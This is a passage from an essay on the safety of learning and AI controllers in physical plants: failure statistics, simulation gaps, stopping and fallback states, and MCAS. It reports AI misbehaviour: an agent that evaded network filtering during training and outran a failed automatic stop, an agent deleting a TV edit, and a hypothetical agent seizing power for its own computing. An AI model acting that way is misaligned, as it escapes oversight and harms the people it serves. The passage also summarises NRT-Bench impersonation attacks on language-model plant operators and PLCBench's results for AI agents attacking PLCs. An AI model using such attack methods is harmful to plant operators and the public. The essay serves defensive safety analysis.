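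*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) also defines risk as an expected cost. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that safety also depends on *epistemic uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge that people could obtain in principle but may be unable to gather in practice. To use the formula, the owner must know p. When a controller has just written its own policy, nobody knows p, and the obvious way to find out is to try the policy and count the failures.

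### Learning from expensive mistakes

Trial and error works well where errors do little harm, as in online advertising, where a bad advertisement loses a click. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that developers of such products can train on billions of data points and measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks. They argue that cyber-physical systems have so many possible outcomes that training examples can't cover even a modest share of them.

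Robotics researchers often practise in simulation to avoid the cost of physical trials. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, one AI model writes a program for a robot and runs it in many variations of a scene. A second model watches videos of the runs and suggests what went wrong, and the first revises the program. They repeat this until every run succeeds or they reach a set number of rounds. The method relies on resetting the scene after every failure. If a robot arm knocks over a pot in a simulated kitchen, the attempt ends and a reset puts the pot back. The team warns against assuming that such resets will be available in the real world.

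With the illustrative figures above, a learner that needed twenty uncaught failures to find a good policy would cost $800,000 on the database and $18 million on the machine. Engineers therefore confine a learning controller to a narrow range of settings, as DeepMind did in Google's data centres. This is sensible, but the controller then gains the least experience of the states where a mistake would be most serious.

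### Counting clean trials

Engineers can also look for evidence that failures are rare. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *95% upper bound* on the failure rate. A policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

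| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 82 years |

Even the failure rate in the last row, 1 in 10,000 per day, means one failure about every 27 years, which would be far too often for an accident that kills people.

Yokogawa's algorithm controlled the Japanese distillation column for 35 consecutive days. Even if every day counts as an independent trial without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 8% a day, or one failure every twelve days. This doesn't mean the column was that dangerous, since engineers also know a lot about its chemistry and can test a controller in other ways. But 35 days without a failure add little to that knowledge.

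More frequent trials do not solve the problem, because trials minutes apart are far from independent. A controller like BCOOLER, which acts every five minutes, takes 30,000 actions in 104 days, but conditions at 2:05 are almost the same as they were at 2:00. The pump station at the underpass could complete all 30,000 during a dry spell, and they would provide no evidence of how it performs in storms. Running many identical stations at once would help more, although stations in the same region would share the same dry spell.

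Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a collision between a truck and a car on autopilot that caused the first known death in over 130 million miles of the system's use. The truck was unusually high and was white against a bright sky, a combination the system was evidently not prepared for, even after all those miles.

### Testing a policy that changes

The 3/n rule also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout. If it changes, the new version may behave differently in the states that matter, and the earlier trials may no longer count toward n. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, note that AI models and prompts change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices are certified and then operate for years or decades. They expect frequent partial upgrades to raise maintenance and recertification costs.

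Suppose a controller's policy changes every two weeks and the plant provides one independent trial a day. Each version then gets at most 14 failure-free trials, so the upper bound never falls below about 19%, even if the plant has run without trouble for years.

Trials run before a policy change sometimes remain valid. If the policy consists of explicit rules, an engineer can see which states a change affects. The pump station's vibration rule does nothing while pump 2 runs smoothly, so earlier trials with a smooth-running pump still count. Retraining a neural network, however, can change its response to any state, and an engineer can't tell which responses changed by reading the network's weights.

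Engineers could also test the learning procedure as a whole. A year of nightly retraining without a failure is some evidence that it is safe to retrain the controller every night and run the new policy. That evidence applies only while the procedure, the plant and the conditions stay much the same. Tests of a separate trip system also remain valid when the policy changes, provided that the controller can't alter the trip system and the new policy doesn't place demands on it that the tests didn't cover.

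### What simulation adds

Failures in a simulator do no physical damage, and engineers wait much less for results. Restarting the simulator restores everything at almost no expense, so r is effectively 1, and a fast one might run 30,000 trials of a new policy overnight. Engineers can also study faults that they would never cause on purpose in a real machine. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest simulating control failures, noisy sensors and incorrect commands from novice operators.

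However, these results apply only indirectly to the real plant. Let s be the policy's failure rate in simulation, and let g be the chance that a real trial differs from the simulation in a way that matters. The real failure rate is then at most s + g. After 30,000 clean simulated trials, the upper bound on s is 1 in 10,000. If g is 1 in 200 (an invented figure), the bound on the real failure rate is 51 in 10,000, and more simulation cannot bring it below 50 in 10,000. To reduce g, engineers have to compare the simulator with the plant and correct the simulator.

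*HarnessPAI* lists sensing errors, delays, variations in physical contact and hardware faults among the problems a robot's program must handle outside the simulator. Even in simulation, small changes can cause failure. Models that succeed in more than 90% of a standard set of simulated tasks do far worse when researchers alter the scene or the instructions. One strong model, π0.5, succeeded in 34.9% of the altered tasks. In one example, researchers moved the plate on which the robot was supposed to put a bowl, and the robot still tried to put the bowl where the plate had been.

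How much the gap matters depends on what the simulator gets wrong. If its estimate of a chiller's energy use is off by 2%, the owner may pay a slightly higher bill. A 2% error in the predicted pressure at which a vessel bursts could destroy the vessel. Engineers also have the least data near such limits, because nobody runs a working reactor until it bursts to calibrate a model. A program that searches for the best-scoring policy will also tend to find policies that the simulator scores too highly. Failing in simulation is therefore a good reason to reject a policy, but passing mostly justifies a cautious trial on the plant.

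### When informational harm is worse

Leaked secrets are the clearest exception to the claim that physical damage is harder to undo. A company can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but a backup doesn't help once a competitor has seen the list or, in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, an outsider has seen the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than harmless reading, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only about half matched. In most of the disagreements, though, the reviewer thought the tool was even harder to reverse. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives further examples of actions that may be impossible to retract, such as submitting a regulatory form or triggering a payment.

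The formula can account for this. If a leak of medical records causes a loss of $20 million and r is 0, then with the same p and d as before the expected loss is $100,000, more than twenty times that of the machine. A company can remedy some leaks, for example by replacing a leaked password before anyone uses it, but patients can't replace their medical histories. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not treat the mistakes of products such as spam filters as safety issues, because they consider any serious human consequence delayed and hypothetical. That seems fair for a misplaced advertisement but would be wrong for a leak of the home address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

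Digital errors can also spread quickly. A faulty update can reach thousands of computers in minutes, and a program that copies every change to a backup will copy the corruption too. As other people use the wrong data, their work comes to depend on it. Gray describes an early proposal to record these dependencies so that a correction could reach every transaction that had used the wrong value, but another researcher found that the records would grow exponentially.

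Restoring an old copy avoids this bookkeeping but can erase good changes along with bad ones. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased someone else's later changes. Merging the versions preserved later changes to a separate paragraph, but the program couldn't reconcile overlapping edits.

Sometimes there is no old copy to restore. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an AI agent deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season and that the backup system had failed. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the whole season again.

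Easy copying also helps with recovery, because repaired software and correct data can spread as fast as faulty versions. Damaged pumps can't be replaced this way. But if the faulty software is a control policy, a thousand pumps may receive it overnight, so fast copying adds to the physical danger.

Physical damage is often local, too. A stopped pump floods one underpass, and a burst vessel usually harms one site and its neighbours, whereas one leaked database can expose millions of people. L can therefore be far larger for an informational system, so physical accidents aren't always worse. This doesn't affect the argument about r. For losses of similar size, the owner of deleted data usually has a much better chance of recovering most of the loss than the owner of a wrecked machine. However, the kind of system is only a rough guide to whether an individual action can be undone. Anyone can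 turn the lights back up after a controller dims them in an office, but nobody can recall the emails a program has sent to customers.

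## Why stopping the controller may not stop the harm

If physical damage is hard to undo, an obvious precaution is to switch off the controller before it causes any. Switching off works well for most software. When Grigorev interrupted the program that was building duplicates of his cloud infrastructure, it stopped building them, and he had time to decide what to do next.

A physical process continues after its controller stops. If someone switches off the reactor's controller while the cooling valve is closed, the valve may well stay closed, and the reaction will keep heating the vessel. Engineers write this as dx/dt = f(x, u), where the rate of change of the state x depends on x itself and on u, the settings of the valves, pumps and other actuators. No value of u is equivalent to doing nothing, so pausing the controller doesn't remove its influence. It leaves u at its last value or at a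 default chosen by the equipment's designers, and either one affects the reactor as much as a deliberate command would.

### The last moment to act

The *safe set* is the range of physical states in which no damage occurs. For the reactor, it includes the combinations of temperature and pressure that the vessel can withstand. The visible accident happens when the process leaves the safe set. The *point of no return* is the state after which no available action can keep the process inside the safe set. It usually comes before the accident, because valves take time to move and heat takes time to drain away. Between the two, the vessel is still intact and every reading may be within its limit, even though the vessel is going to burst.

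*Process safety time* is the time from the start of a fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the remaining margin by the speed at which the process is using it up:

process safety time = (harmful value − starting value) / rate of change

Engineers take the alarm setting as the starting value, so their figure leaves out the time between the fault and the alarm. They often don't know exactly when a vessel would fail, so they use its design limit as the harmful value. They then check the result in a simulation, because the rate of change is seldom constant.

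Engineers disagree somewhat about when the interval should end. In the process industry's standard, as quoted by Akintoye and Harrow, it ends at the hazardous event. In a more general standard, quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, it ends at the deadline for completing the protective action. These two points can be far apart in a reactor, because the temperature may keep rising for a while after the cooling valve is fully open. A member of the committee revising the process standard told the podcast of the safety consultancy Kenexis (2025) that the existing definition only partly helped engineers work out how fast equipment must respond. The committee was drafting a new term, *maximum equipment response time*, for that purpose.

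### A tank that keeps filling

Suppose a tank can hold 10 m³ of liquid and contains 6 m³ when its controller wrongly opens the inlet valve. The net inflow is 0.5 m³ per minute, so the process safety time is (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 minutes. If operators switch off the controller but the valve stays open, the tank will still be full 8 minutes after the valve opened.

The valve takes 30 seconds to close. If liquid keeps flowing at the full rate during that time, another 0.25 m³ enters the tank. The last chance to prevent a spill is therefore when the tank holds 9.75 m³, after seven and a half minutes. For the next 30 seconds the tank isn't full yet, but closing the valve can no longer prevent a spill.

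An automatic device that starts closing the valve at once stops the level at 6.25 m³. A person who needs 11 minutes to notice and diagnose the problem has the valve closed after 11.5 minutes. By then 5.75 m³ has flowed into a tank with room for 4 m³, and 1.75 m³ has spilled onto the floor. The point of no return therefore depends on which responses are available. It is 9.75 m³ with the automatic device but 4.25 m³ with only the person, and the tank already held more than that when the fault began.

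Eleven minutes is quick by industry standards. Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. They cite guidance that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this when safety depends on the alarm. They also simulated three faults in a distillation column at a plant designed to make para-xylene, an industrial chemical. In the first, a closed refrigerant valve let the gas leaving a compressor heat up from its normal 62 °C. The alarm sounded at 80 °C, and the compressor's limit was 120 °C. In the second, pressure built up in the column, and in the third, liquid drained from the bottom of it. The time between alarm and limit was well below the recommended minimum in all three, so they concluded that an operator's response to an alarm could not count as effective protection.

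A controller that writes its own policy can also reduce the time people have to respond to a fault, without breaking a rule. Suppose the operators used to keep the tank at about 3 m³. A wrongly opened valve would then have taken 14 minutes to cause an overflow, and the person responding needs 11.5 minutes. A learning controller finds that a fuller tank lets it do more of its pumping at night, when electricity is cheap, and settles on 6 m³. No alarm sounds, because 6 m³ is well inside the safe set, but the owners may still be counting on response time they no longer have. To keep that time, they would have to give the controller a minimum time to overflow as well as a limit on the level.

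### Momentum and leftover heat

A moving vehicle needs distance to stop. If v is its speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

vτ + v²/(2a)

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², needs 50 metres to stop: 10 during the delay and 40 while braking. If an obstacle appears 45 metres ahead and the vehicle only brakes, it will hit the obstacle about three seconds later at about 7 m/s. Steering might avoid the collision if there is room. Switching off the driving software would be worse than braking, because the vehicle would keep rolling unless it brakes by default.

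In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to stop. But regulators can limit its speed so that it can stop in time. At 10 m/s, the vehicle in the example would need only 15 metres to stop, so a much later warning would still be early enough for its controller.

Similarly, shutting down a nuclear reactor ends the chain reaction almost immediately, but the radioactive material that the reaction has produced keeps decaying and giving off heat. This *decay heat* starts at a few per cent of the reactor's full power and falls over the following hours and days. In a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, even 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away almost 50 tonnes of water an hour. The reactor therefore still needs cooling, and a shutdown command that also stopped the cooling pumps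 could destroy it.

Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the halt was supposed to prevent, Perez explains, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. A machinery standard distinguishes cutting the power at once from cutting it after a controlled stop. Under American law, a federal court that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger must let the employer shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

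### Halting a model in 35 seconds

AI companies have been working on faster ways to stop their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. One safeguard, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, is a central system for its research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

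Somebody first has to notice the problem and decide to stop the controller. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in September, when an agent found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after a question first got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. An automatic stop should have ended the training run but failed, and employees shut the run down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If the agent had opened the tank's inlet valve instead, the tank would have overflowed four minutes before the alert.

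Even a 35-second halt that worked perfectly wouldn't keep the tank from overflowing. Suppose someone decides to intervene the moment the valve opens. The model stops issuing commands 35 seconds later, when about 0.3 m³ has flowed in, but the valve is still open and the tank overflows at eight minutes. OpenAI's system controls computing work, where stopping the output is most of what is needed, so this example is not a criticism of it. In a plant, the halt would be useful because it would prevent the model from issuing more bad commands or reopening a valve that an operator had just closed, but somebody or something would still have to close the valve.

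Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. That is a sensible default for research on a model, where stopping the output is safe. But if the software that manages a reactor's cooling stopped sending commands whenever its supervisor crashed, a minor computer fault could become dangerous. Remote shutdown adds another weakness, since the command may be delayed or lost. It suits machines that are safe when stopped and can tolerate a delay, such as a warehouse conveyor or a mower in an empty field.

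Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models independently classified incidents from a public database, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the legal authority to use it was mostly missing in cases of informational or economic harm, and the technical means were mostly missing in cases of physical harm. The 80% may be too high for AI in general, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to enter an incident database. The contrast between the two kinds of harm is more informative, although it depends on how well the models judged what could have been done.

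### Asking a person first

Many proposals for safe automation require a person to approve important actions. Whether this works depends on what the process does while the controller waits for approval. A slow reply only delays production if the tank is idle and the controller needs approval to open the inlet valve. But if the tank is already filling and the controller needs approval to close the valve, another half a cubic metre flows in every minute until someone replies.

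Engineers could therefore require approval for actions that add material, heat or speed, and let the controller take protective actions on its own. They would have to work out which actions are protective in each plant. Closing a valve protects the tank, but closing the cooling valve endangers the reactor. At the pump station, which actions are protective depends on the weather.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of plants without a human in the loop, and urge caution because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in. The threshold has to leave that person enough time to act. In the tank example, where the operator needs 11 minutes, it can't be above 4.25 m³ if the valve might be open, even though the tank is less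 than half full at that level.

An operator who knows the controller's rules can often recognise a bad command within seconds. If the controller has recently generated its own rule, the operator first has to work out whether an unusual valve position is a fault or a deliberate way to save resources, which leaves less time to act.

People also miss things when they have time. Perez notes that they tend to defer to automation even when it is wrong, and that their attention fades when they watch a process that seldom needs intervention. In February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a Boston-area station passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two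 minutes. The faster response is what one would hope for from such a campaign, though two incidents prove little.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the less demanding of its two classes of safety alarm as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. According to separate HSE guidance, operator action typically fails on 1 in 10 occasions when it is needed, and on 1 in 100 at best. For the hypothetical machine in the previous section, raising the chance of catching a harmful action from 50% to the typical 90% would cut the expected loss from $4,500 to $900, which is still well above the database's $200.

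### Handing control back

An AI controller can also hand over control when it runs into problems. CISA and its partners advise that every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners should set thresholds for doing so. Conventional automation can take over within one cycle of the control loop. Luo and colleagues' BCOOLER, for example, could fall back to the ordinary building controller. This works if the old controller can handle the plant's state at handover, which isn't certain when a learned policy has put the plant in a state it never reached under the old rules.

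Manual control takes longer. An operator has to understand the state of the plant before doing anything useful, and a handover with 9 m³ in the tank leaves two minutes, and the valve takes half a minute of that. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Regular practice helps, as does training people to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses. For example, an operator who hears liquid rushing into a tank can tell that it is filling without relying on the level reading.

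Manual control makes the most sense where the process is slow, the staff practise it, and the handover happens well before the point of no return. A controller that hands over only after exhausting its own options will tend to do so when operators have the least time to recover.

### Choosing a state to fall back to

The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. Perez objects that the law doesn't specify what counts as a safe state. Defining one for every machine would be hard. Analog Devices observes that the safe state for a large spinning motor is usually stopped, but not when the motor is on an aircraft in flight. CISA and its partners likewise tell owners that each sector has its own safety states and procedures.

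| Process | Possible result of just switching off the controller | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Filling tank | The inlet valve stays open and the tank overflows | Close the inlet valve |
| Chemical reactor | The feed continues and the cooling valve stays where it was | Stop the feed and keep cooling |
| Underpass pumps in a storm | The pumps stop and the water rises | Run both pumps from a simple float switch |
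| Road vehicle | It rolls on | Brake, preferably out of the traffic |
| Nuclear reactor after shutdown | Decay heat builds up if the cooling pumps stop too | Keep cooling, with a separate power supply |
| Aircraft in flight | It may leave its course or lose height | Keep flying under a simpler autopilot or a pilot |

Designers can build some of these fallbacks into the equipment. A spring can push the tank's inlet valve shut whenever its power or signal fails, and another can push the reactor's cooling valve open. Neither spring needs software or a person to work, and the controller can't change them by writing a new policy. Trip systems are similar, but they respond when a measurement reaches a limit, so they can act while the controller is still running.

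A fallback also has to remain safe for long enough. A vehicle that stops on a railway crossing is safe only until the next train arrives, and a battery that can run a reactor's cooling pumps for eight hours is not enough if the power is out for two days. Some fallbacks also work only in certain circumstances. A vehicle needs working sensors to find a place to stop out of traffic, so if it is stopping because its sensors are faulty, braking in its lane may be the best it can do.

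The people or equipment that take over may also have to repair damage. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, and the country would need stored water for the days their output took to recover.

### Slow processes

Many physical processes leave people enough time to act. If the tank were ten times as large, with 60 m³ in it and the same inflow, it would take 80 minutes to overflow, and the operator needs only 11.5. A large building may take hours to become uncomfortable after its cooling fails. For such processes, human approval is practical and a remote operator has time to intervene. Giving every heating system the safeguards of a reactor would waste money and attention. Some grid failures, however, develop within seconds,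 too fast for anyone to approve a response.

Owners may stop requiring approval even when there is enough time for it. Google switched its data centres' cooling to direct control because approval was laborious, even though the operators had time for it.

Slow changes are also easier to miss. Nobody watching a screen will notice a reading that moves by a tenth of a degree an hour, and a learning controller may make hundreds of small adjustments that each look reasonable. Slow processes are often slow to recover, because the mass that delays heating also delays cooling. It can therefore become too late to prevent damage hours before the damage occurs.

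Spare time helps only if someone knows about the fault. Akintoye and Harrow recount how, at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a failed level sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from sounding. An independent switch should have cut off the inflow automatically, but it failed too, and the tank overflowed and exploded. A larger tank would have taken longer to fill, but the operators still wouldn't have heard an alarm.

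## Damage by direct command of equipment

At the Buncefield depot, nobody heard an alarm because a sensor had failed. A false reading can do more harm when a controller acts on it, because the controller may then give the command that causes the accident. Damage by direct command can also start when a controller with accurate instruments follows false messages from an outsider, or when an intruder takes over the controller and sends commands through it.

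### The right response to a false reading

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people, while one of its flight-control programs was following its rule correctly. Boeing had added the program, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), because the new model's larger engines tended to lift the nose when the *angle of attack* was already high. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS followed a rule of roughly this form:

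```
if (angle_of_attack > limit) and (flaps are up) and (autopilot is off)
then turn the stabiliser nose-down for up to 10 seconds
```

Each MCAS activation could turn the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch if the angle reading was still too high. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

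Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report on Lion Air Flight 610 (2019), found that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The evening before the crash, another crew flew the aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. On the next flight, on 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

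Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported that soon after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off in March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to almost 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. This crew also cut the motor's power, but MCAS had already turned the stabiliser a long way, and at the aircraft's high speed the force of the air made it too hard to move by hand. Cutting the power left the actuator in its last position, just as switching off the reactor's controller would leave the cooling valve closed. The pilots apparently restored the power, MCAS turned the stabiliser again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff.

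Investigators still disagree about why that sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor and wanted the report to say more about the crew's actions. Either way, MCAS received a false number and acted on it. Pushing the nose down would have been right if the aircraft had been about to stall, so MCAS would have passed a test of whether it followed its rule.

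In a separate 2019 report, the NTSB examined how Boeing had assessed the danger. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an unexpected nose-down movement. It had tested their reactions to this movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. A real failure also shook the control column as a stall warning and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots had to interpret all of these at once. The owners of the overfilling tank would make a similar mistake if they measured an operator's response time with only one alarm sounding.

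Before the MAX could fly again in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration required new software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough on the MAX because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A reactor needs cooling, so its designers would need a third thermometer or a safe default for the valve.

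Engineers could read the MCAS rule and see that it depended on one sensor, but this dependence would be much harder to spot in a learned policy. Suppose a neural network trains on years of data from two working sensors. Their readings are nearly always the same, so the data hardly determine how much weight to give each, and the network may rely almost entirely on one. It would perform well until that sensor failed. Engineers could look for this by changing one input at a time, much as the BCOOLER team did with its temperature setpoint, but they would have to test every sensor and repeat the tests whenever the network retrained.

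### Language-model operators and false messages

A controller built on a language model can also be misled through messages. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated nuclear power plant. Five agents, all using the same language model, ran the control room: a senior operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator limited to minor actions, and a safety adviser who reviewed decisions.

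The attacker was another language model that could only send messages. It might pose as a regulator, a plant manager or a supplier, or send its messages through a compromised assistant program that the operators consulted. It could send up to ten messages per session, and after each one it received a short summary of what the message had triggered.

Suppose an attacker posing as the plant manager sends an agent a message asking for an exceptional action. If the agent believes the message, it requests the action. Fixed rules then classify the request by the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant. They reject forbidden actions and let minor ones take effect at once, while actions with more impact need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor. The simulator then updates the plant's temperatures, pressures and flows, and checks six critical safety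 functions, such as removing heat from the core. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of these functions.

Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions, with the messages unchanged, against four models. They also ran 574 new sessions against each of two of these models, in which the attacker could adapt its messages to the model's responses.

| Operator model | Successful attacks among 149 replayed sessions | Of these, sessions that beat no other model | Success rate of fresh attacks |
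|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 | Not tested |

The four models' failures barely overlapped. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. This is roughly what we would expect by chance. If each model failed independently at its own rate, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and there would almost certainly be no session in which all four failed. The models therefore seem to have neither opposite weaknesses nor one big shared weakness, at least against these attacks.

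Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel requiring all four models to approve an action would have blocked all 50 successful attacks. They call this an upper bound because a real panel would be slower and an attacker could adapt to it. Vetoes can also be dangerous. In one simulated accident, coolant leaks out and the operators have to authorise emergency injection. Under a unanimity rule, an attacker would need to persuade only one of the four models to block it.

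The fresh attacks succeeded far more often than the replayed ones, and they reversed the ranking of the two models that faced both. One reason is presumably that the attacker could adapt. Another may be that the researchers replayed only sessions with at least three attacker messages. Nearly all successful attacks worked within the first three messages, so this rule probably excluded many of the quickest successes. The range of 8.7% to 12.1% therefore more likely understates than overstates how often a determined attacker would succeed. However, all four models are small and well behind the best of late 2026, and the plant is a simplified text simulation.

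The defences had uneven results. Lee and colleagues added ten safeguards, including checking senders' signatures, requiring two agents to agree on major actions and requiring operators to cite a procedure. With all ten, the success rate of fresh attacks fell from 27.1% to 20.2% on GPT-5.4-mini but rose from 36.4% to 38.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the safety adviser had a larger effect. In a plant running normally with all the safeguards on, it cut the rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

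With the defences, successful attacks fell from 15 in 72 sessions to 1 in 72 for GPT-5.4-mini, a drop too large to attribute to chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they rose from 24 in 72 to 31 in 72. That increase could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the defences failed to help that model than that they harmed it.

In the logs, the adviser approved many requests from false authorities when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 that it vetoed when it ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which may explain why it didn't help. An adviser that runs on the same model as the operators may accept the same false message, just as a trip system that reads the controller's faulty thermometer will miss the same overheating. Attacks on the approval step also succeeded in 37.5% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 49.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. A human supervisor might be harder to fool than the simple program, but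 would still depend partly on the operators' explanation of why they needed the action.

### Controllers that intruders take over

An intruder who controls equipment can damage it without persuading anyone to act. The best-known case is the malicious program Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. Two 2011 publications analysed it: *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien for the security company Symantec, and *Stuxnet*, by the control-systems consultant Ralph Langner. The program spread through ordinary Windows computers but interfered only with programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that ran a particular arrangement of equipment. That arrangement matched the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where gas centrifuges spin at very high speed.

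From time to time, Stuxnet made the PLCs command the wrong motor speeds, which put the spinning rotors under damaging stress. During these attacks, it sent readings recorded during normal running to the operators' software. It then let the plant run normally for weeks before the next attack. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Outside analysts think Stuxnet was the likely cause, although Iran hasn't published a full account.

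The false readings were as important as the false commands because they hid the problem from Natanz's operators. The operators may have had plenty of time to respond, but they didn't know they needed to.

The Triton malware, which investigators found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the trip system. Johnson, Caban and colleagues (2017) analysed it for the security company FireEye in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*. Intruders reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers and tried to reprogram the controllers from there. Some of the controllers failed an internal check, went into their safe state and shut the process down. The owner's investigation of the shutdown exposed the intrusion. FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably stopped the plant by accident while preparing to cause physical damage.

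Disabling a trip system does no damage by itself. If an intruder removed a reactor's temperature limit, the reactor would run normally until something else, such as a closed cooling valve, raised the temperature.

### From access to a sustained effect

Stuxnet's makers evidently knew a great deal about one plant before they attacked it. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could learn what they needed to know about a plant during an attack. They connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a vessel with a level and a temperature to control, and a set of four connected tanks. Each of five models attacked every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

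Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, some live readings and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank more than 85% full. The agent had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its stored values affected the process. It had an hour and 100 actions, and it succeeded only if it held the harmful state for 30 seconds. The researchers scored the runs with fixed rules and independent records because an agent's account of its progress might be wrong.

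| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%, but rates varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but it was not reliable, succeeding all three times with only 9 of them.

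In 98 runs the agent never read valid data from the PLC. Two of the four PLCs accounted for 96 of these failures because their communication methods were harder for the agents to work out. Zhou and colleagues warn owners not to rely on this difficulty for protection. When they repeated the test with a software PLC that used one common method for every process, the agent changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and reached the goal in 30. An unfamiliar protocol delays an attacker who lacks the right knowledge but doesn't reliably keep them out, and a better model may work it out faster.

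In another 62 runs the agent changed a value that affected the process but couldn't sustain the harmful state. The PLC's control loop was still running and tended to correct the disturbance. The single tank was the easiest target, and 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value there reached the goal. With the four connected tanks, only 11 of 33 did, because the agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full while each change affected several levels.

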